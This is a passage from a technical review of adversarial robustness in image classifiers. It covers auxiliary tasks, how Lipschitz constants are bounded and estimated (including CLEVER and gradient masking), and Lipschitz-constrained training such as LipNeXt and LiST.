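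The baseline was also weak. Adversarial training without an auxiliary task gave 27.01% accuracy under AutoAttack here, while Lee and Lee's larger network reached 48.53% without one. An auxiliary task may help a poorly trained network more than a well-trained one.

The weighting made a large difference. With equal weights, the vehicles-or-animals task gave a robust accuracy of 32.16%, below the 39.09% without any auxiliary task. Attacking both tasks during training gave 36.50% with vehicles or animals and 24.80% with rotation, in each case lower than attacking only the main task. Kucer and colleagues had found the opposite for rotation, so no single rule about what to attack holds across these methods.

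Some of the largest gains were in chest X-rays. Ghamizi and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease a higher score than one without it, so random guessing would get 50%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, training the network to also predict the patient's gender raised the AUC under attack from 58.75% to 83.34%. For edema, a build-up of fluid, training it to also identify shuffled pieces of the image raised the AUC from 55.68% to 70.47%. However, training it to also predict age made the atelectasis classifier worse.

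### Which tasks help

The most consistent influence on robustness is whether the auxiliary task relies on robust features that the main task can also use. This would explain why an ImageNet task helped a CIFAR-10 classifier more than a house-number task did, and why distinguishing vehicles from animals helped more than rearranging shuffled image pieces. It also fits the earlier two-feature network, where stretching the robust feature barely changed the certified radius but stretching the fragile one reduced it.

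However, the same auxiliary task can help in one setting and hurt in another. Depth estimation improved segmentation under attack in Mao and colleagues' experiments, but in the GAT experiments it reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy from 39.09% to 0.5%. Reconstructing the image instead raised robust accuracy from 39.09% to 42.23%, and predicting a summary of the image's edge directions raised it to 44.59%.

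Even when two tasks are related, their input gradients can point in different directions. Across the adversarially trained networks in the GAT study, robust accuracy was lower when the main and auxiliary tasks' gradients were more closely aligned, with a correlation of −0.87. This agrees with the averaging theorem, in which aligned gradients cancel less. A good auxiliary task therefore seems to be one that shares robust features with the main task but is vulnerable to different changes in the input.

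These studies do not report local Lipschitz constants alongside margins. Their robustness gains are evidence against the idea that auxiliary losses generally weaken robustness, but do not show that such losses leave the Lipschitz constant unchanged, because wider margins could have offset a larger constant.

The benefit of an auxiliary task also depends on the supply of good training data. With only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the vehicles-or-animals task raised robust accuracy from 8.37% to 22.42%, a larger gain than with the full dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar advantage with unreliable labels. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels, and rotation prediction reduced the average error on correctly labelled test images from 27.4% to 21.8%. The rotation targets were correct however bad the class labels were, so the encoder still had a reliable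 signal to learn from. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test these networks against adversarial attacks, but if rotation prediction also keeps a network from memorising wrong labels, it would remove a known source of adversarial examples.

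## How well the constant of a trained network can be measured

Researchers use "Lipschitz constant" for the results of very different calculations. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the norms of a network's layers to get an upper bound on the true constant. Yang and colleagues searched around each image for the steepest change they could find, which gives a lower bound on the true local constant. These bounds can differ by many orders of magnitude for a deep network, so two papers can report very different constants for similar networks without contradicting each other.

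### Why exact computation is hard

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output that adds up the hidden units, each unit is either on or off for a given input. The output's gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. The l2 Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum that any input can produce.

Suppose a network has two hidden units, with weight vectors (3, 1) and (−1, 2). The gradient's length is 3.16 when only the first unit is on, 2.24 when only the second is on, and 3.61 when both are on, so the constant is 3.61. Checking every combination is easy here, but 20 units have about a million combinations and 100 units have about 10³⁰.

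Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the constant is NP-hard even for networks with two weight layers. They started from the known NP-hard problem of choosing numbers σₖ between 0 and 1 to maximise the sum (h₁·σ)² + (h₂·σ)² + … for given vectors hᵢ. They built a network whose squared gradient length equals this sum, with σₖ = 1 if unit k is on and 0 if it is off. The sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum when every σₖ is 0 or 1. The vectors are also linearly independent, so each combination of on and off units occurs for some input. A fast method for finding the constant would therefore solve the original problem too, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

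NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out exact answers for small networks or good bounds for particular large ones. For networks with up to about five inputs, Scaman and Virmaux could find the constant quite accurately by computing the gradient on a fine grid.

### Upper bounds from the weights

The product bound takes less computation than any other upper bound. Scaman and Virmaux's algorithm AutoLip extends it to any network built from operations whose derivatives have known bounds, and for a plain ReLU network it gives the product of the spectral norms. Scaman and Virmaux assigned the sigmoid a Lipschitz constant of 1 instead of the ¼ that Luo and colleagues give, which keeps the bound valid but multiplies it by four for each sigmoid layer.

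The product bound is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out as the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose a network has two layers of two units each, with a ReLU between them, and each layer stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged. The first layer stretches the first coordinate, and the table shows how the network's true constant depends on the angle between that coordinate's axis and the direction that the second layer stretches.

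| Angle between the stretched directions | Product bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 100 |
| 45° | 100 | 71.4 |
| 60° | 100 | 51.4 |
| 80° | 100 | 21.8 |
| 90° | 100 | 10 |

At 90°, a change that the first layer has made ten times longer points in a direction that the second layer leaves alone.

The error in the product bound multiplies with depth. In wide layers, two random directions are almost perpendicular, but a ReLU can improve their alignment by switching off the units where they have opposite signs. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the best overlap this can achieve is about 1/π, or 0.32. If every layer stretches one random direction far more than all others, the product bound is therefore too high by a factor of about π per ReLU layer. With five weight layers and four ReLU layers between them, the factor is π⁴, or about 97.

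Their second algorithm, SeqLip, accounts for this misalignment. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it searches for the combination of active units that gives the largest norm. In wide layers it has to use a greedy search, which can miss the largest norm, so the result there only approximates an upper bound. For AlexNet, AutoLip gave 36.2 million and greedy SeqLip gave 5.45 million. Szegedy and colleagues' much lower product for AlexNet came from a different set of trained weights.

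LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives an upper bound that considers all the layers together. It relies on a property of ReLU units: if a unit's input changes by d, its output changes by some amount Δ between 0 and d, so Δ(d − Δ) ≥ 0. The small network that computes |x| by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) shows why this helps. If x changes by d, the inputs of the two units change by d and −d, so their output changes satisfy

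Δ₁(d − Δ₁) ≥ 0 and Δ₂(−d − Δ₂) ≥ 0.

Adding these inequalities, doubling the result and rearranging gives

(Δ₁ + Δ₂)² ≤ 2d(Δ₁ − Δ₂) − (Δ₁ − Δ₂)² ≤ d².

The output therefore never changes by more than the input does. This bound of 1 is exact, while the product bound is 2. In a larger network, LipSDP gives each unit's inequality its own non-negative weight and uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to find the weights that produce the lowest bound. The computation becomes demanding as the number of units grows. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, chose not to use tighter estimates because the computation required would have restricted them to small datasets such as MNIST or, at most, CIFAR-10.

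### Lower bounds from gradients and pairs of inputs

At any input where the network is differentiable, the spectral norm of its Jacobian is a lower bound on the global constant. Khromov and Singh computed this norm for many training images and kept the largest value. The average over the images is also a lower bound, but a weaker one.

The change in output between any two inputs, divided by the distance between them, is also a lower bound on the constant. If the inputs are far apart, this bound can be much too low because it averages over any steep stretch between them. For example, if a function rises by 0.5 over a distance of 0.01 and is flat everywhere else, its constant is at least 50, but two points 1 apart on either side of the rise give a slope of only 0.5. Khromov and Singh found that comparing pairs gave worse estimates than computing Jacobians. Yang et al. and Park et al. reduced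 the problem by searching only within a small ball around each image.

All these searches can miss the steepest point. Inside each linear region of a ReLU network, the Jacobian is constant, so a small step doesn't change its norm and a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. Scaman and Virmaux therefore tried simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point in order to escape a local maximum. In a ten-layer network with only two inputs, the largest gradient it found was 5.77, while a grid search found one of 17.1.

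Khromov and Singh argue that the largest Jacobian norm over the data is close to the constant that matters in practice. They trained a small classifier on points in a square. The largest norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2, only 6% higher, at a million points spread over the whole square. The product bound was 389.1. The network was steepest near the decision boundaries, and some training points lay close to them.

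They also looked for steeper places in larger networks. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and made a million blends of them. The norms at the blends were higher than at the original images, but by less than a factor of two. Adversarially changed CIFAR-10 images raised the estimate only slightly. These checks make it less likely that the network is far steeper near the data than the lower bound suggests, but they could all have missed a small steep region.

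### Gaps between the bounds

The next table compares upper and lower bounds for networks that Scaman and Virmaux trained. The lower bound is the largest value they found in any search.

| Network | Lower bound | SeqLip | Product bound | Product bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 4 layers | 6.56 | 21.47 | 33.04 | 5 |
| Two inputs, 10 layers | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 | 1,126 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, 4 layers | 25.5 | 86 | 174 | 7 |
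| Convolutional, MNIST, 10 layers | 107.8 | 820,000 | 4.5 million | about 42,000 |

With two inputs, the grid search should come close to the true constant, so almost all of the gap comes from the upper bound. For the MNIST networks, which have hundreds of inputs, part of the gap could come from steep places that the searches missed.

Khromov and Singh found a far larger gap in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the upper and lower bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. A gap of 10⁴⁰ is a factor of about 6 per layer if it is spread evenly over 50 layers.

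The two bounds can also give different estimates of how much the constant has changed. In a network with a hidden width of 256, training multiplied the lower bound by 63 and the upper bound by 66. At a width of 65,536, it multiplied the lower bound by 40 but the upper bound by only 10. A study that recorded only the upper bound would report a quarter of the growth measured from the Jacobians.

Studies of label noise have a similar difficulty. In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, the product bound of a small MNIST network fell steadily as more labels were wrong. Khromov and Singh used the lower bound for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that it rose with the number of wrong labels while a network could still fit them, then fell once there were too many to fit. The two results are compatible because the studies used different bounds, networks and data.

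### CLEVER

A sampled maximum is usually too low, because the samples rarely hit the steepest point. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to correct for this with a method called CLEVER. It estimates the local constant of a logit difference and converts it into an estimated certified radius. For an image x, its predicted class c and a rival class j, the method works as follows:

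1. Calculate the margin g(x), the logit of class c minus the logit of class j.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R = 5 around the image.
3. Compute the gradient of g at each point, measure its length in the norm dual to the attack's norm, and keep the largest length.
4. Repeat the sampling 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, and the fitted value serves as the estimate of the local constant.
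6. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

The method repeats these steps for every rival class and takes the lowest score, so that the result covers attacks towards any class. For example, if the margin is 3 and the largest sampled gradient has length 5.6, the sample alone gives an estimated radius of 3/5.6 ≈ 0.54. If the fitted distribution ends at 6, the CLEVER score is 3/6 = 0.5.

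The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the rescaled maxima of large random samples converge to a limiting distribution, it must belong to one of three families. A finite Lipschitz constant requires a distribution with a finite upper end, and only the reverse Weibull family has one. Weng and colleagues tested the fit, and for nearly all images they could not reject it. But a good fit to the sampled maxima does not prove that the upper end is right, because a narrow, steep region that the samples miss does not affect the fit.

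CLEVER is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the constant. If it underestimates the constant, its score overstates the safe distance, and an attack that succeeds within that distance proves the error. Weng and colleagues checked for this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network output a chosen class. With a random target class and l2 distances, the score exceeded the successful attack's distance for 2% of ImageNet images on ResNet-50 and 23% on Inception-v3, though they describe the excess on Inception-v3 as fairly small.

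The excess was larger in a network with one hidden layer trained on CIFAR-10. When the target was the most likely rival class, the average CLEVER score was 0.599, but the attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262. So the score was far too high for at least some images, even though the network had no defence that hid the gradients.

The sampling may be part of the reason. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and almost all the volume of a ball in so many dimensions lies near its surface. About 99.8% of points drawn uniformly from an l2 ball of radius 5 around an image are more than 4.99 from the image. The samples therefore give little information about the steepness within 0.3 of the image, where the attacks succeed.

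An older method that fits an extreme-value distribution to slopes between pairs of points did much worse. In a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with the same choice of target class, its average score was 2.195, compared with 0.123 for CLEVER, while the attack needed a perturbation of only 0.188.

### Gradient masking

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead attacks, as a matter of degree. Researchers who suspect masking usually have to design a stronger attack for that specific network, which takes time and gives them no simple way to compare networks.

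Some defences mask the gradient by putting a step without a useful derivative in front of the network, such as JPEG compression or rounding each pixel to fewer brightness levels. Others make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The loss surface can also be misleading only very close to each image, where the gradient points away from nearby adversarial examples. An attacker can replace the missing derivative with an approximation, attack the logits instead of the saturated probabilities, or take a small random step before following the gradient.

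Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that gradient masking defeats CLEVER as well as gradient-based attacks. His example is an ordinary, vulnerable network with an added first step that rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels. The network's predictions hardly change, and an attacker can still fool it by moving pixels from one level to another. But the rounding function has zero gradient everywhere except at the jumps between levels. Random samples almost never land exactly on a jump, so CLEVER samples only zero gradients and estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero, as it would for a constant function.

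CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short ramp. If the ramps take up a thousandth of each step, their slope is 1,000, so the true constant can be up to 1,000 times that of the original network. Narrower ramps raise the constant further and are harder for random samples to hit. An image has thousands of pixel values, so the ramps must be extremely narrow for every sample to miss them, but the argument works for any width.

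He also pointed out that computers store numbers with limited precision. Strictly speaking, every function on a computer is either constant or changes in jumps, so the theory's conditions never hold exactly. When a hidden unit saturates, its gradient can round to zero, and CLEVER does not detect this. Users therefore can't tell from a good score whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

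*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final probabilities, and that its many random samples are likely to reach beyond any small region of misleading gradients. The paper adds that CLEVER is intended for network designers, who know about any staircase in their own network. A designer can compute the network's gradient at the rounded image and ignore the derivative of the rounding step, because rounding changes the image only slightly.

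The test used a DenseNet-121 and 100 ImageNet images. When the target was the most likely rival class, the average l2 score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with each colour channel reduced to three bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The scores also fell for the other two choices of target. With the corrected method, neither defence falsely appeared to make the network more robust.

The reply resolves the staircase example when the designer knows where the staircase is. It gives no way to detect unintended masking, such as saturation in the hidden units, and it does not turn an estimate into a guarantee. The corrected score also uses the network's gradients without the rounding step's derivative, so it no longer estimates the Lipschitz constant of the complete function.

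Gradient masking can make a network look both flatter and more robust than it is, which would falsely support the claim that flatter networks are more robust. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant computed from the weights avoids overestimating flatness, and a gradient-free attack can reveal overestimated robustness.

### Attention layers

Transformers have no global upper bound on their Lipschitz constant. A self-attention layer replaces each token, a vector that represents a word or part of an image, with a weighted average of all the tokens. In standard dot-product attention, the weights are the softmax of the dot products between tokens.

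The simplest case has single numbers as tokens and no learned weights. Let the tokens be 0, a and −a. The dot product of the first token with each of the three is zero, so each gets a weight of ⅓ and the first output is 0. If the first token rises slightly, the weights shift towards a and away from −a. They shift at a rate proportional to a, and the values that they multiply also have size a, so the effect grows with a². The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is exactly

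⅓ + ⅔a².

This equals 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. Larger tokens always give a steeper function, so no finite L works for all inputs.

On a bounded set of inputs, the constant is finite. If all tokens in this simple layer lie between −B and B, its l∞ constant is at most 1 + 2B², however many tokens there are. Changing the averaged values contributes at most 1. Each token's effect on the weights in its own average adds at most B², because the variance of numbers between −B and B cannot exceed B². The other tokens' effect on those weights adds at most another B². The bound is 3 for B = 1 and 201 for B = 10. In a real transformer, the bound also depends on the learned matrices, and any comparison has to state how large the tokens may be.

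For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh reported only lower bounds, which they computed from the Jacobians at 50,000 images.

### Jacobian estimates for image watermarks

A recent example outside classification shows how much the meaning of a reported constant depends on the measurement method. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) studies systems that hide a message in an image. A decoder network maps the image to a feature vector, from which the system reads the message. If a small change to the pixels moves this vector far enough, an attacker can erase or forge the message.

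Gesny and Giboulot used power iteration, which avoids computing the whole matrix, to estimate the largest singular value of the decoder's Jacobian at 100 ImageNet images. The averages were 1,079 for PixelSeal, 595 for VideoSeal and 120 for TrustMark. For comparison, they list Broken-Arrows, an older system whose wavelet transform preserves distances and therefore has a constant of 1 by design.

The value of 1 is an exact global constant, while the other figures are average sensitivities at single points. The network may be steeper elsewhere in any ball around one of the images. This matters because Gesny and Giboulot also give the usual guarantee that the smallest successful change is at least the required movement of the feature vector divided by the Lipschitz constant. That guarantee is valid only if the value used for the constant is an upper bound.

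These figures can rank the three neural systems by robustness only if we also know how far each system's feature vector has to move, which plays the same role as the logit margin in a classifier. If PixelSeal and TrustMark both needed a movement of 10, dividing by the averages would give pixel changes of about 0.009 and 0.083. If PixelSeal's features were instead nine times larger and needed a movement of 90, its pixel change would also be about 0.083.

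### What a comparison with attacks requires

To prove that an auxiliary loss has raised a network's Lipschitz constant, a study needs a lower bound for the network trained with the loss that exceeds an upper bound for the network trained without it. Suppose the constant is between 30 and 5,000 without the loss and between 60 and 4,000 with it. The lower bound has risen and the upper bound has fallen, so the constant itself could have moved in either direction. For large networks, the gap between the bounds is usually far too wide for a proof, so studies have to compare estimates made by the same procedure with the same settings.

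Before anyone can compare such an estimate with attack results, the study has to report:

- **The function.** The constant may belong to the encoder, the logits, a logit difference or the loss.
- **The norm and the pixel scale.** The constant for pixel values from 0 to 1 is 255 times the constant for values from 0 to 255.
- **The region.** For a local constant, this means the images and the radius of the ball, which should match the size of the attack.
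- **The kind of number.** Readers need to know whether it is an upper bound, a lower bound or an estimate, and how many samples, steps and restarts produced it.
- **The margins.** The study should give the ratio of margin to constant for each image, because the average margin divided by the average constant can hide the images that are easiest to attack.
- **Checks for masking.** These should include a gradient-free attack and an adaptive attack, as well as more search steps for the constant itself.

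## Whether holding the constant down restores robustness

If a large Lipschitz constant makes a classifier vulnerable, lowering it without changing anything else in training should make the classifier harder to attack. Researchers have tried penalties on steepness near the training images, limits on the norm of each layer, and networks made entirely of layers that cannot stretch distances. Penalties only encourage a small constant, but limits that hold exactly for every layer guarantee an upper bound on it, which gives a certified radius for each image.

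### Penalties on input gradients

A small attack of size ε can raise the loss at an image by about ε times the length of the loss's input gradient. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, used this to show that adversarial training with a one-step attack roughly amounts to minimising

loss + ε × average length of the input gradient.

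They also describe a penalty on the largest gradient in each batch, which is closer to a Lipschitz constant. But they warn that even the largest gradient over all the training data can grossly underestimate the constant.

Neither penalty certifies anything, and a confident network can keep both low without becoming flatter. With two classes and cross-entropy, the length of the loss gradient is 1 − p times the length of the logit difference's gradient, where p is the probability of the correct class. Suppose a linear classifier's logit difference has a gradient of length 100 and p is 0.999. The loss gradient then has a length of only 0.1, but the logit difference is about 6.9, so the decision boundary is 0.069 away.

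A measure of vulnerability that Finlay and colleagues propose fails on the same example. It estimates the distance to an error by dividing the rise in loss needed for the error by the length of the loss gradient. The loss is 0.001 at the image and 0.693 at the boundary, so the estimated distance is 0.692/0.1, or about 6.9. This is a hundred times the true distance, because the estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising at its initial rate.

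Gradient penalties improve robustness, but by less than one would expect from the measured Lipschitz constant. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, gradient regularisation lowered the constant almost as far as adversarial training did, but gave only half as much robust accuracy.

### The encoder theorem and sampled slopes

A penalty can also act on the encoder alone. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen prove that a limit on the encoder's Lipschitz constant gives a robustness guarantee for the whole classifier. Suppose the encoder has Lipschitz constant L around an image, and the head's prediction stays the same when the image's features change by e or less. An input change of e/L or less moves the features by at most L × e/L = e, so it doesn't change the prediction.

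A GLVQ head picks the class of the nearest prototype. Its guaranteed radius in feature space, within which the predicted class cannot change, is half the difference between the distance to the nearest prototype of another class and the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class. If these distances are 5 and 3, the feature radius is 1, and an encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 2 gives an input radius of 0.5. Halving all features and prototypes would leave the input radius at 0.5, because it would halve both the feature radius and the Lipschitz constant.

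To keep the encoder's constant near a target L, Khan and colleagues add random noise to each training image x to create a neighbour y. They then add this penalty to the classification loss, with a weight λ:

max(0, ‖e(x) − e(y)‖² − L² × ‖x − y‖²).

Here e(x) is the encoder's output. The penalty is zero if the features differ by no more than L times the distance between the images. Computing it takes only one extra pass through the encoder per batch, while adversarial training needs several forward and backward passes for each attacked image.

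They set L to 0.032 and λ to 10, and trained small convolutional encoders with and without the penalty. The table shows results for the GLVQ head. The attack distance is the average l2 change the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to alter a prediction. The last column shows how often sampled pairs of training images still exceeded the target slope. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, without → with penalty | Attack distance, without → with penalty | Pairs above the target slope |
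|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.82% → 98.09% | 1.57 → 2.93 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.18% → 76.49% | 0.194 → 0.194 | 95% |
| Imagenette | 76.40% → 67.19% | 0.387 → 0.414 | 55% |

On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubled the attack distance. Under PGD with an l∞ size of 0.20, the penalised GLVQ network kept about 52.9% accuracy, while the accuracy of every network without the penalty fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the attack distance did not change, but the penalised GLVQ network did best under FGSM and PGD. The gain on Imagenette was smaller than the variation between training runs.

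The paper is inconsistent about the linear and support vector heads on CIFAR-10. According to its results section, the penalty clearly helped both heads against small attacks, and the advantage shrank as attacks grew larger. According to its discussion, neither head improved.

A stronger penalty keeps more pairs within the target but can greatly reduce accuracy. Raising λ from 1 to 100 reduced the share of CIFAR-10 pairs above the target from 100% to 40%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.12% to 67.00%. On Imagenette, accuracy fell from 76.36% to 30.69%.

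Random noise is also a weak test of steepness, because it rarely points in the direction that the encoder stretches most. If the encoder is nearly linear over the sampled distances, its average squared stretch in a random direction is 1/784 of the sum of its Jacobian's squared singular values, where 784 is the number of pixels in an MNIST image. Khan and colleagues measured an average stretch of 0.028 on MNIST, so the square root of that sum is about 28 × 0.028, or 0.78. With 16 features, the largest singular value is between about 0.2 and 0.78, at least six times the target of 0.032. They accordingly describe the robustness of their networks as empirical, not certified.

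They also warn that their early tests made the networks look much more robust than they were, because the attack followed the gradient of the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty. The penalty plays no part in the prediction, so an attack should ignore it. Their final tests left it out, but used a single random start for each attack and did not include AutoAttack.

### Limits on layer norms

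A limit on each layer's spectral norm applies to every direction and every input. Luo and colleagues describe several versions. One adds the squared spectral norms of all the layers to the loss. Another, spectral normalisation, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that no layer can stretch a vector. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalise the Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix. If W has at least as many rows as columns, this penalty is zero only when every singular value of W is 1.

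A network with 1-Lipschitz activations and no skip connections has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if every layer's spectral norm is at most 1. A penalty enforces this condition only approximately. If the Parseval penalty settles at 0.1 for a layer, the squared singular values can reach 1.1, so the spectral norm can be as high as 1.05. For fifty such layers, the product of the norms, which bounds the network's constant, can reach about 11.

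Spectral normalisation enforces the limit directly but can erase information. Dividing a matrix with singular values 10 and 1 by its spectral norm leaves singular values of 1 and 0.1. If five layers each shrink the same direction tenfold, a difference along it becomes 100,000 times smaller, and any margin that depends on it almost disappears. The Parseval penalty discourages this because it pushes small singular values up as well as large ones down.

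The evidence that softer limits improve robustness is weak. Roth and colleagues found that penalising spectral norms hardly changed how much networks amplified small changes to images. In Liang and Huang's tests, the strongest penalties on layer norms lowered robust accuracy for all four architectures.

### Networks that cannot stretch distances

Networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction usually rely on orthogonal matrices. A square orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects a vector, so it preserves the vector's length, and the product of several such matrices is also orthogonal. The product bound is therefore exact for these linear layers.

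ReLU would lose much of this advantage because it replaces every negative value with zero. Luo and colleagues describe an alternative called MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs and so preserves the length of the vector. For example, MaxMin turns (3, −1) into (−1, 3), while ReLU turns it into (3, 0).

MaxMin can also give a tighter product bound than ReLU. The small ReLU network that computes |x| by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) has a product bound of 2. A MaxMin network can compute |x| by turning x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting it into (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2), and combining the two values with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2. Every layer then has a constant of 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the exact constant of |x|.

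A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have certified radii that are too small, because its slope may be less than 1 between an image and the boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes signed distance classifiers, which aim for a gradient of length exactly 1. For two classes, such a classifier's score is the distance to the boundary, so the certified radius equals the size of the smallest successful attack.

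Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most certified networks had no more than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation by treating each training step as a small rotation. In two dimensions, a rotation by 0.01 radians is approximately I + A, where A has rows (0, −0.01) and (0.01, 0). This approximation lengthens every vector by a factor of 1.00005, which would compound to 1.65 over 10,000 steps. Adding A²/2 reduces the growth over those steps to about 0.001%. LipNeXt uses this kind of approximation, with more terms for larger steps, and restores exact orthogonality once per pass through the training data.

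Hu and colleagues also replaced convolutions. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and can also reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some features by one position and mixes them with orthogonal matrices.

The resulting networks have up to two billion parameters, and their results kept improving with size, whereas earlier certified networks soon stopped benefiting much from added size. Hu and colleagues report the best ordinary and certified accuracy among comparable methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

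### Changing only the limit

A 1-Lipschitz network differs from an ordinary one in architecture as well as in its constant. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test by training one constrained version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different limits L on its l2 constant. For comparison, it also trains a standard ResNet-18, with and without PGD adversarial training. The AutoAttack results in the table are for perturbations of l2 size 0.5, and the fourth column is accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy.

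| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct predictions that survive | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 75% | 55.89% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 66% | 62.12% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 54% | 47.20% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 48% | 30.83% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 37% | 0.77% |
| Standard | 92.95% | 0.28% | 0.3% | – |
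| PGD adversarial training | 86.99% | 61.88% | 71% | – |

Each reduction in L made correct predictions more stable. This strongly supports the claim that lowering the constant helps, because the networks share an architecture and none trained on attacked images. Robust accuracy still fell between L = 4 and L = 1, because the network with the tightest limit misclassified many more images even without an attack.

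Limiting the Lipschitz constant L works because cross-entropy depends on the absolute size of the margin between logits, even though rescaling the logits changes no prediction. With two classes, a margin of 5 brings the loss down to about 0.007. At L = 128, a network can reach this margin as little as 0.03 from the decision boundary, but at L = 1 it needs a distance of at least 3.5. A tight limit therefore keeps the loss high for images fairly close to the boundary, so training keeps pushing the boundary away from them. Galloway and colleagues described the same effect for linear classifiers with short weight vectors.

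The certificates greatly underestimate robustness when L is large. At L = 128, only 0.77% of images are certified at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, yet 32.76% withstand AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.5. Certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of √2 × 128 × 36/255, or about 26, and training with cross-entropy does almost nothing to push margins that high.

### The temperature in Lipschitz Scaling Training

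Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) uses the network's confidence to choose L automatically. In a well-calibrated network, confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration after training, divides all the logits by one number T, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out images. T is above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one.

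Like any rescaling of the logits, dividing by T leaves the certified radius unchanged. Chiron and colleagues instead feed the temperature back into training. After each pass through the training data, they compute T and set

new L = old L / T.

If L is 50 and T is 1.25, the next limit is 40. The network then continues training under the tighter limit, which can move its decision boundary. Early in training, predictions are uncertain and T is below 1, so the limit rises. As the network becomes overconfident, T exceeds 1 and the limit falls until T settles near 1. On CIFAR-10, starting limits from 0.01 to 10 led to final values with a spread of less than 3%. Once the limit settles, training continues with the held-out images included.

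The final limit was about 34.7 on CIFAR-10. The network's average calibration error was 0.79%, compared with 4.72% for the standard network, and its ordinary accuracy was 86.59%. But its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.29%, below the 51.80% at a fixed limit of 4. Choosing the limit by calibration therefore gives a reasonable compromise rather than the most robust network. The paper is also inconsistent about certified accuracy at this limit, with 34.52% in one table and about 25% to 26% in another.

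LiST becomes more robust with a separate setting that subtracts an offset from the correct class's logit during training, so the network needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. With an offset of 3, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 53.04% and certified accuracy at 36/255 to 63.06%, while ordinary accuracy fell to 76.93%. Tsuzuku and colleagues had earlier used an offset that grows with the constant L, adding √2 × c × L to every other class's logit to aim for a certified radius of c. A network cannot reach the required margin just by enlarging all its logits, because that enlarges the offset too.

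### The gap to adversarial training

In the LiST experiments, adversarial training beat the most robust constrained network by about nine percentage points under AutoAttack and ten on ordinary images. Its correct predictions were slightly less stable than those at L = 1, but there were far more of them. Unlike adversarial training, the constrained networks provide a proof that no attack below a stated size can succeed. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, the proof requires only a single forward pass, because it depends only on the margin and the known constant. Randomised smoothing, another way to certify predictions, has to classify many noisy copies of each image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

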